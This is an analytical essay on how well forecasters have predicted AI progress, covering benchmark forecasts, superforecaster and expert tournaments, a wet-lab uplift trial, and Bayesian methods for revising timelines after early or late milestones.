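Some of the superforecasters' early pessimism came from news they had missed. Steinhardt points out that their first-round 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55% because they had failed to anticipate Minerva. The domain experts may simply have heard about Minerva in time.

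Across all 38 questions in the tournament that produced the 2.3% figure, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and about quantities that change slowly.

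### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By late 2024 more people were forecasting benchmark scores, and the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people about AI progress in the coming year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior people who expected fast progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

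| Benchmark | Task | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

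Two of the five forecasts were almost exact. The largest error was on Cybench, the only cyber benchmark, where scores rose by 47 percentage points instead of the expected 27. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two likely causes. Some hadn't extended the existing trend and had only remarked that the test was hard. Others thought developers would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that was good at hacking would attract scrutiny. The Cybench result could have been foreseen, since the security forecast in AI 2027 had the leading company at 80% that December.

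The "score at the time" column overstates some of the gains. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. Respondents who answered afterwards had much less progress left to predict.

Respondents did worse on OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium, 65% for the same step in model autonomy, and 30% for a step from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. Respondents' average Brier score on these questions was about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

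Specialists can also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel that includes highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy experts and technical staff at frontier AI companies (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (FRI, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). After new results from GPT-5.2 and other models, FRI concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is only one benchmark, though. The panel has since also forecast METR's time horizon (FRI, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

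### Forecasts that were too fast

Forecasters most clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast Meserole cited, from a 2025 paper by Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn, was 87% for early 2026, which proved too high. AI Digest's respondents predicted 88% for the end of 2025, which was seven points too high. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%.

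These misses were small when measured in time. Mythos Preview scored 93% in April 2026, above all three forecast levels, so the first two levels were reached at most about three months late, and AI 2027's less than a year late. By contrast, the 2021 forecasts for MATH were off by three years.

AI 2027 also made many other quantitative predictions. AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, checked these against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, it divided the actual rate of progress by the predicted rate, so 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall result was about 0.65. At that rate, a change that the scenario has taking 12 months takes about 18. This is a pace factor (the time a milestone took divided by the time forecast for it) of about 1.5, where anything above 1 is late.

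The measured pace of progress depends on how the graders average the 15 predictions. Seven of them concern computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In a later re-evaluation, the AI Futures Project put the pace at about 70% to 90% of the prediction, so progress predicted to take 12 months would take about 13 to 17 months.

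Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than in June as predicted. METR's 80% time horizon on coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the scenario's underlying model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the project had published, but that curve contained an error, so a reader who relied on it would have concluded that AI was progressing much more slowly than forecast.

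One very low score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the score was low mostly because the estimate of the initial speed-up had been revised. Lowering that estimate can make progress appear to lag the forecast even when the speed-up is growing as fast as predicted.

The AI 2027 scenario was not a median forecast either. Lifland, a co-author, at one point gave a median date of around 2031 for AI with broadly human-level abilities, years later than in the scenario. Progress could therefore be slower than in AI 2027 and still be as fast as he expected, or faster.

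### Test scores and physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Most of them expected this after 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives o3's score as 43.8%. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

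That summer, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial of practical skill. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 experts and superforecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

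| Group | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference between the groups. They also overestimated the success rate of novices who had only the internet, so part of their error was unrelated to AI. The virologists among them made the largest errors, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with language models. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence of what novices could do with later ones.

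Forecasts of physical technology in FRI's 2022 tournament were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The same tournament produced the low AI forecasts, so its participants were not simply cautious about technology in general.

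Some real-world effects of AI came faster than forecast, however. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, though, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

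Revenue and laboratory work differ because customers can pay for a better model on the day a developer releases it, whereas a novice using the same model still has to keep cells alive for weeks. Progress on some digital tasks has been slow too. *Hurtling through 2026* checks predictions about what AI agents can do and finds that agents are still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish. It attributes this to agents lacking the reliability and judgement for a project of that size, despite an obvious commercial incentive to develop them.

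The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes predictions for the next twelve months, has the longest record covering both kinds of milestone. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. An analysis of its predictions up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, gives these results by topic:

| Topic | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
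| Industry, including adoption and products | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |

Predictions about adoption and products did better than predictions about research, so use does not always lag behind ability. Predictions did worst on topics that depend on factories, acquisitions and governments. This ranking is tentative because most topics had only four to ten predictions, and the report's authors judged their own predictions. The misses were mostly about timing. In 2018, for example, the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade conflict. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

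### Unresolved forecasts

Questions about when something will happen have a bias that can make even perfect forecasters look too slow. Suppose that forecasters give dates for 100 milestones. Each has a median of 10 years and the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. The probability that a milestone arrives within t years is

P(by year t) = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 10)

and after three years this is 1 − 0.5^0.3 ≈ 0.19. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, about 19 of the 100 milestones arrive in the first three years. All 19 are at least seven years ahead of their median date, and on average they are more than eight years ahead. Someone who reviews only the resolved forecasts would conclude that the forecasters are always far too slow. The other 81 milestones, some of which will take 20 or 30 years, do not appear in the review.

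| Years since the forecasts | Milestones reached | Reached before the 10-year median | Early share of those reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 19 | 100% |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 20 | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 30 | 88 | 50 | 57% |

The early share takes decades to fall towards 50%, its correct value. Large-scale AI forecasting is about five years old, and many of its most important questions have median forecasts ten or more years away, so most reviews of it still correspond to the first rows of this table.

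In Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), forecasters predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. The question resolved on 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the crowd's median date of 28 November 2025. If no AI had won, the question could have stayed open until the end of 2079, and reviews of resolved questions would have excluded it while it was open.

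A reviewer can correct for this by including the open questions. The reviewer adds up the probabilities that the forecaster gave to each milestone arriving by today, then compares the total with the number that have arrived. In the example, 100 questions at 19% each give 19 expected arrivals, and 19 milestones have arrived, so the forecasts are calibrated.

This calculation makes the virology result less surprising. FRI's survey covered 13 AI capabilities, and most experts expected them between 2030 and 2040. Suppose each had a median arrival time of eight years and a constant chance of arriving, independently of the others. A particular capability would then have about a 4% chance of arriving in the first six months, but the chance that at least one of the 13 would is about 43%. One milestone arriving more than five years ahead of its median is therefore hardly evidence of a bad forecast.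 FRI thought it likely that a second capability had also been reached, and the chance of two or more arriving that early is about 10%. The real forecasts were probably worse than these figures suggest, because experts who expect steady progress consider arrival in the first six months less likely than a constant chance implies.

A reviewer can also list open predictions separately. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of an essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. Leaving out the open and too-early predictions would raise the share on track from three out of eight to three out of four.

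Predictions with a fixed deadline, like those in the State of AI Report, avoid this bias because each one is graded after a year. The benchmark forecasts for a given day avoid it too. Both are therefore better evidence than the gold medals, although the medals attracted more attention.

### Checking the percentiles

Adding up forecast probabilities tests whether as many milestones arrived as forecasters expected. A reviewer can test whether forecasters give enough probability to very early dates by measuring how often events arrive before the stated 10th, 25th and 50th percentile dates. For calibrated forecasters, these shares are 10%, 25% and 50%. Each share should be calculated over all questions whose percentile date has passed, whether or not the event has happened, and no others.

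In the example with 100 milestones, the 10th percentile is at 1.5 years, the 25th at 4.2 years and the median at 10 years. After three years, the reviewer can check only the 10th percentile. If 10 milestones arrived within 1.5 years, the forecasts were accurate at that percentile. If 30 did, the forecasters gave too little weight to early arrival, and if only 2 did, they gave too much. In all three cases, every milestone reached so far would have arrived years before its median date.

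The informatics medal arrived a few weeks before 1 March 2025, the crowd's 25th percentile, but a single case is weak evidence about whether the crowd's forecasts were too late.

When a forecast is for a benchmark score on a fixed day, a score near the top of the forecast range is equivalent to an early arrival. The next table counts the results that fell in the fastest 10%, 25% and 50% of what forecasters thought possible. It leaves out FRI's mathematics medal, because that question was about a date and has an answer only because an AI reached gold level. The FRI rows assume that each published probability is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

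| Forecasters | Scores checked | Fastest 10% | Fastest 25% | Fastest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, forecasts of 2021 | 4 | At least 2 | At least 2 | 3 |
| FRI's superforecasters, 2022 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FRI's domain experts, 2022 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Hypermind's forecasters and the superforecasters clearly underestimated the pace of progress. Each group had two results in the fastest 10% of the outcomes it forecast, where a calibrated forecaster would have one result in ten. The domain experts also tended to underestimate progress, but none of their three results was in the fastest 10%.

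### Other distortions

These counts treat each benchmark as separate evidence, but MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all measure what language models can do, so one better model can raise all three scores. The superforecasters' probabilities for the three results average 12%, while a calibrated forecaster's would average 50%. A calibrated forecaster would have an average this low about 0.8% of the time if the benchmarks were independent, and about 12% of the time if they all rose and fell together. The domain experts averaged 30%, and a calibrated forecaster would average that low about 12% of the time with independent benchmarks and 30% with linked ones, so the experts may just have been unlucky.

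The wording of a question can move its date by months or years, as with Kalshi's contracts on Mythos. FRI reports that systems reached gold level at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025. But in forecasts listed alongside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023), the crowd expected a publicly available language model to win gold in January 2026 and an open-source AI to do so in June 2026. It gave a 36% chance that nobody would win the main prize before 2028.

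Rules about permitted tools have a similar effect on scores. MATH's creators intended the test for systems without a calculator. A reader of Steinhardt's second review pointed out that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% when it could run code, while the score that counted was 69.6%. The paper that reported the 69.6% score also described a method that added about ten percentage points, but that method broke the rule on training data.

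People also tend to remember the largest surprises, so anyone who judges forecasters by the cases they can recall will overestimate how often AI milestones arrive early. The jump to 50% on MATH is a standard story about AI forecasting, but few people mention that progress on altered images was slower than forecast in the same contest. The medal that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance is also much better known than the tournament's failed forecasts of carbon capture.

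### The rate for each kind of milestone

The fixed-date benchmark forecasts give a rough estimate without the bias from unresolved questions. Hypermind's contest provides four results for 2022, FRI's tournament three, AI Digest's survey five, and the paper by Pimpale and colleagues one. The score was above the central forecast in 10 of these 13 cases. Two of those 10 forecasts, for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were almost exact, and excluding them leaves 8 of 11. Either way, scores exceeded the central forecast about three-quarters of the time, compared with the half expected from calibrated forecasts.

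If the 13 results were independent, 10 or more would land above the median forecast by luck about 5% of the time. They aren't independent, since MATH and MMLU each appear twice and SWE-bench Verified accounts for two of the three results below the forecast. The evidence for early arrival is therefore moderate, and it is weaker for recent forecasts than for older ones. In 2021 and 2022, results were often near the upper limit of what forecasters thought possible. For 2025, forecasters who expected fast progress were close on two benchmarks, underestimated progress on two and overestimated it on one.

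The forecasts were too slow on two tests, one of which was Cybench, and the cyber models of 2026 also exceeded their trend. This gives some reason to expect a larger forecast error for cyber skills than for AI in general, but the two observations are not independent, because Cybench was one of the tests that showed the 2026 jump.

Too few real-world milestones have results to calculate what percentage arrived early. Revenue exceeded its forecasts, but progress was slower than forecast on three measures that depend on physical work (novices' success in the laboratory, the cost of hydrogen and the amount of captured carbon). An open-weight model's score on an exploit-building test is a benchmark result, so it is more likely to reach a given level before the median forecast date than after it. The date by which attackers cause a given amount of damage with such a model also depends on people,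 targets and defences, so the benchmark record does not justify making that forecast earlier by the same amount.

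## How much an early arrival should change a forecast

How much an early arrival should change the forecasts for later milestones depends largely on how unlikely the forecaster thought it was. Someone with thirty forecasts should expect about three events to arrive on or before their 10th-percentile dates, so three such arrivals are no reason to revise the other forecasts.

### The size of the surprise

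A forecaster who recorded only a median date can't tell whether an early arrival was luck or a sign that the forecast was wrong. Suppose the median for a milestone was month 24, and it arrives in month 12. If the forecaster had put the 10th percentile at month 11, the chance of an arrival by month 12 was about 12%, and luck is an adequate explanation. If the 10th percentile was month 18, and the distribution had the same general shape, the chance was about 0.1%, and the forecaster should suspect that the forecast was badly wrong or that the milestone has not really arrived.

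How far a forecast should move also depends on how likely the milestone was under a rival view. After an exchange in November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gives 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. Although Christiano considered a gold medal unlikely, it would only double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view, because Yudkowsky considered it unlikely too. Christiano counts this doubling as one bit of credit. No medal would shift the odds towards Christiano's view by a factor of only 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1.

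One commenter thought that even a doubling was far too much and suggested a factor of about 1.05, because neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet is poor evidence about their wider views of AI because each had thought about the contest for only a few hours.

### Four explanations

There are four main reasons why A might arrive twelve months early, and they have different consequences for B.

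A may have been easier than the forecaster thought. In that case only the forecast for A was wrong, and B stays at month 48. The olympiad gold of July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, was partly such a case. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. He rated all five problems that Google's and OpenAI's models solved at 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May 2025, and its specialised AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Neither of the new models solved the sixth problem, rated 50. Their main advance was in reliability, since each got only one submission and the five proofs had no logical gaps.

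Christiano had thought that an AI with four annual contests to enter would probably meet at least one easy set of problems, and he wrote in advance that a gold medal won without solving the hardest problems would change his view less. Someone who had not followed AI mathematics since 2022 still had good reason to revise their forecast a lot in July 2025, but mostly because of the earlier results they had missed.

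Progress may instead have made a one-off jump and then continued at the old rate. In that case, everything on the same path comes twelve months sooner, and B moves to month 36. Large jumps are uncommon. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events in the history of technology that were each worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. These counts don't give a frequency, because the researchers began with cases that people had suggested as possible jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which does try to estimate a frequency, finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimates that about 4 would pass a stricter check, though its author thinks this may be too high. AI Impacts looked for jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress, so jumps of a few months, like the estimated lead of Mythos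 Preview, may be much more common.

The underlying rate of progress may instead be faster. If AI has advanced at twice the expected speed since the forecast, B arrives in month 24. A jump and a faster rate are hard to tell apart at first, because a jump is often the start of a faster period. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* includes the example of the 62.5-metre Pyramid of Djoser, which was far above the earlier trend in building heights. A series of taller pyramids followed, but then nobody built anything taller than the tallest of them for nearly four thousand years. A forecaster who treated Djoser as a one-off jump would have underestimated building heights within decades, while extending the faster rate would have led to overestimates for millennia after the tallest pyramid.

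Finally, the test result may exaggerate the capability. If so, A has not arrived, its forecast stays open, and there is no reason to change the forecast for B. For example, GLM-5.3 used memorised code in tests of flaw-finding, so its results may overstate its ability to find flaws.

A milestone between A and B can help to separate these explanations. In this table, C has a median date of month 36:

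| Why A came in month 12 | C | B |
|---|---|---|
| A was easier than thought | Month 36 | Month 48 |
| One-off jump | Month 24 | Month 36 |
| Rate twice as fast from the start | Month 18 | Month 24 |
| Misleading test, A still open | Month 36 | Month 48 |

After a jump, each later milestone arrives twelve months ahead of its forecast. If the rate has doubled, the lead grows from 12 months for A to 18 for C and 24 for B. Real dates scatter around these values, so the forecaster can rarely tell from C alone which of the two happened, but C provides some evidence long before B is due.

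### Shifting, scaling and a Bayesian compromise

A pure shift subtracts A's 12-month lead from B's forecast of month 48, which moves B to month 36. Full proportional scaling multiplies 48 by A's pace factor of 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5, which moves B to month 24. Both rules treat all of A's lead as evidence about when B will arrive.

B would arrive even sooner than full scaling implies if progress sped up only recently. Suppose progress ran at the expected rate for six months and then sped up. At month 6, A was still 18 months away at the old rate, but it arrived 6 months later, so the new rate is three times the old one. The 24 months of old-rate progress between A and B would then take 8 months, and B would arrive in month 20.

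A Bayesian calculation divides A's lead into a part that other milestones share and a part that belongs to A. It uses natural logarithms, so that arriving in half the expected time and arriving in twice the expected time count as errors of equal size:

ln(actual time ÷ forecast time) = ln(shared pace factor) + A's own deviation

Before A arrives, the forecaster considers the forecasts right on average, so the log of the shared pace factor has a mean of 0. Let its standard deviation be 0.3, so a shared pace one standard deviation faster than expected cuts every waiting time to 74% of its forecast. Let A's own deviation have a standard deviation of 0.5. Together, these put the 10th percentile for A's arrival at about month 11 and the 90th at about month 51.

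A's log error is ln(12 ÷ 24) = −0.69. The share of it that the forecaster should attribute to the common pace is the variance of the pace divided by the total variance:

weight = 0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26

The new estimate of the log pace factor is therefore 0.26 × −0.69 = −0.18, and the pace factor is about 0.83. The forecaster now expects milestones to take 17% less time than originally forecast, although A took 50% less.

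The date for B also depends on what explains the rest of A's lead. If A was merely easy, the rest has no bearing on B, whose median becomes 48 × 0.83, or about month 40. If the rest was a jump that put all of AI ahead, the lead persists, and only the 24 months between A and B need adjusting:

12 + 24 × 0.83 ≈ month 32

The same rule suits cases where B can't happen before A. A capability can't become broadly available until some model has it, so if the first model gets it early, broad availability tends to come early too, unless open-weight developers then take longer than expected to catch up.

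These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty that remains. The chance that the shared pace is slower than the original forecasts assumed is still about 24%, down from 50% before A arrived. If A was merely easy, the forecaster's 80% range for B moves from months 23–101 to months 19–82. A defender who plans for the 10th percentile has about three months less to prepare.

Doubt about whether A arrived reduces the revision further. If there is a 30% chance that the test was misleading, the average estimate of the pace factor is about 0.89, and the forecast for B moves to about month 43 instead of month 40.

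The choice of definition has a similar effect in the main case. This calculation uses Cheng and colleagues' forecast of 6 to 12 months, with 9 months as the median and the same spreads as in the example. If the milestone is matching Mythos Preview at exploit-building, GLM-5.3 reached it about 3.2 months after the forecast. That gives a shared pace factor of about 0.76, which shortens the forecaster's other timelines by about a quarter. If the milestone is a match across many tests, it had not been reached by 16 October, and the pace factor is about 1.04, which lengthens those timelines slightly.

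### Several early arrivals

One early milestone gets a weight of 0.26 because A's own deviation could easily account for most of the lead. The deviations of several milestones tend to cancel out. If five independent milestones each arrive in half the expected time, the variance of their average deviation is a fifth as large:

weight = 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.25 ÷ 5) = 0.64

The estimated pace factor is then e^(0.64 × −0.69), which by coincidence is also about 0.64. B's median date moves earlier, to about month 31, even if all five milestones were partly easy.

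Milestones in AI are seldom independent, because one strong model can pass several benchmarks at once. If the deviations have a correlation of r with one another, the 0.25 ÷ 5 in the formula becomes 0.25 × (1 + 4r) ÷ 5:

| Correlation between the five deviations | Weight | Estimated pace factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Five early arrivals with a correlation of 0.5 provide less evidence than two independent ones. Five results from different developers, in different months and on different kinds of task, would justify a much larger revision than five scores from one launch.

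### When the expected event does not come

Each month that passes without A is also evidence. Its effect on the expected remaining wait depends on how the chance of arrival changes over time.

If a milestone that hasn't arrived yet has the same chance of arriving every month, the time already waited doesn't change how much longer the wait should be. A milestone with a median wait of 24 months still has a median wait of 24 more months after two years without arriving. Radioactive atoms decay this way, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Lindy Effect* (2023), a paper on why some things last longer the older they are.

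But forecasters rarely know the monthly chance, and they can learn about it from how long they have waited. If the chance were high, the event would probably have happened by now, so each month without it makes a low chance more likely and lengthens the expected wait. Ord shows that this happens even when the true chance never changes. Someone watching an atom that hasn't decayed learns that it is probably of a stable kind, though the atom itself is no more stable than before. Ord traces the idea to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who considered a series of identical trials with an unknown chance of success. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of success on the next trial after n straight failures is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After four failed attempts, the fifth has a one in six chance.

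In a simple version of this uncertainty for waiting times, the probability of still waiting after t months is 24 ÷ (24 + t). This distribution has a long tail, and its median remaining wait grows by a month for every month already waited. The next table compares it with a constant known chance and with the forecast for A from the example, all starting with a median of 24 months.

| Months without the event | Constant known chance | Forecast for A | Unknown constant chance |
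|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 more months | 24 | 24 |
| 12 | 24 | 14 | 36 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 48 |
| 48 | 24 | 12 | 72 |
| 72 | 24 | 13 | 96 |

After four years without the event, the remaining wait is one year in one column and six years in another. The forecast for A is log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time is normally distributed. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026), a study of how long stored facts stay current, notes that the chance of the event under this distribution rises to a peak and then falls. The remaining wait for A therefore shrinks at first and later grows slowly. If the total spread on the log scale were 1 instead of 0.58, the remaining wait would hardly shrink at all, and after 48 months it would be 29 months.

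Which column to use depends on what the forecaster knows about the process. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises a related rule by Richard Gott that predicts how long something will last from its age alone. When Gott was 46, the rule gave him a one in three chance of living past 139, because it takes no account of how long people are known to live. A forecaster who knows a relevant time scale should include it.

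For a capability on a measured trend, the doubling time provides such a scale. Time passing without the capability's arrival should lengthen the expected remaining wait only moderately, since each new model brings the threshold closer. Ord finds that the wait does not lengthen at all if the underlying chance of arrival grows exponentially. A developer's decision to publish a model's weights or a government's decision to lift a ban follows no such trend. The long-tailed column is a better guide for those events, and a long period without one should make the forecaster expect a longer wait.

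The continued absence of A is also evidence about when B will arrive. If A has not arrived by month 24, its median date, the estimated pace factor in the example rises to about 1.13 and the forecast for B moves from month 48 to about month 54.

### Why nobody can plan to revise in one direction

Forecasters who move B earlier when A comes early, but don't move B later when A hasn't arrived, will keep moving their dates earlier even if their original forecasts were right. In the example, A has a 12% chance of arriving within the first 12 months, which would move B earlier, to about month 37 on average. There is an 88% chance that it doesn't, and B should then move later, to about month 50. Weighted by their probabilities, these two moves cancel exactly on the log scale.

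The general rule is that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Christiano's forecast shows the rule at work. He wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to about 40%. He gave the medal 8%, so its absence by the end of 2025 would have had to lower the 25% to about 23.7%:

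0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%

He could thus be 92% sure that his probability would fall and still be consistent, because the likely fall was small and the unlikely rise was large. Lewis (2023) explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that only the average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, has to equal the current forecast. The forecast doesn't have to be equally likely to move either way, though people often assume it does. Questions with a deadline show this most clearly. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within 12 months and the same chance every month. There is a 94% chance that the first month passes without the event and the forecast drops to 47%, and a 6% chance that the event happens and the forecast rises to 100%. Most forecasters on such a question will correctly lower their forecasts month after month.

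*Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies the rule to people who become more worried whenever they see a better model. In one example, a person gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If they say 10% today, they haven't accounted for the 80% chance that they will later say 50%.

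The same holds for dates. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that next spring's models will finish a certain cyber range, and would expect B in month 36 if they do and month 48 if they don't. Today's expected date should be 0.8 × 36 + 0.2 × 48, or about month 38. If the models then finish the range, the forecaster should move the date only about two months earlier.

Carlsmith shows that a forecaster should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow x-fold, so someone whose probability is 1% should be at least 90% sure it will never reach 10%. He also gives an example, credited to Katja Grace, in which people should expect to grow more worried about something that probably won't happen. A boat is heading down a river, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk is 8%. A sign a mile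 ahead will tell them if there is no waterfall, so they are 80% sure that their risk will soon rise to 10% and 20% sure that it will drop to zero. A forecaster who thinks an AI milestone is likely but harm from it is unlikely is in a similar position until the milestone arrives.

### How much movement is normal

The rule about averages also limits how much forecasts should move in total. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). They prove that a rational person's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who change their minds a lot without becoming more certain are, on average, reacting to noise.

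Their illustration is someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. It starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16, and after the second toss none is left. If the coins land heads and then tails, the forecast goes from 25% to 50% to 0%:

(0.25)² + (0.50)² = 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16

This movement of 5/16 is well above the expected 3/16, even though the person made no mistake. Two heads also produce a movement of 5/16, but if the first coin lands tails, the movement is only 1/16. The average movement across the four equally likely outcomes is 3/16, as the theorem requires.

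A single path is weak evidence of bad forecasting for the same reason. For a forecast that starts at 50% and ends in certainty, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational person's total movement exceeds about 2.07 at most 5% of the time, and they suspect the true limit is nearer 1.3. One swing from 10% to 90% adds only 0.64 (0.8 squared), so a path needs two or three such swings before it looks suspicious. Very little movement on a single path does not show bad forecasting. If a candidate will win an election unless she makes a gaffe, each quiet day raises her chances slightly, and the forecast that she wins may go from 50% to certainty in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

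The test becomes useful with many paths. In the 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Prices on a large sports betting exchange moved by about the right amount, once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

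Augenblick and Rabin extend the result to forecasts of quantities, including dates. The expected squared movement in the expected date equals the expected fall in its variance. Someone whose date has a standard deviation of 24 months should expect squared movements to total 576 (24²) by the time the event happens. One revision of 24 months would reach that total, as would sixteen revisions of 6 months. Without a stated spread, movement has no limit, because almost any sequence of expected dates could be normal for a forecaster who puts enough probability on very distant dates. Critics who point out that someone's date for an AI milestone moved five years in two years therefore need to know how uncertain that person claimed to be.

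Most people should also make small revisions more often. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that changing a forecast by one percentage point in most weeks can be rational, though people tend to revise in larger steps because they only occasionally think about the number. Under the theorem, a forecast that starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25. A one-point change contributes 0.0001, so if all the news came in one-point steps, settling the question would take 2,500 of them on average.

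### Objections to the calculation

The weight of 0.26 looks exact, but it comes from two standard deviations that the forecaster chose. The pace factor is quite sensitive to the prior spread of the shared pace:

| Standard deviation of the log pace | Weight | Pace factor | B if A was merely easy | B if A's lead persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.97 | Month 47 | Month 35 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.83 | Month 40 | Month 32 |
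| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Month 34 | Month 29 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.57 | Month 28 | Month 26 |

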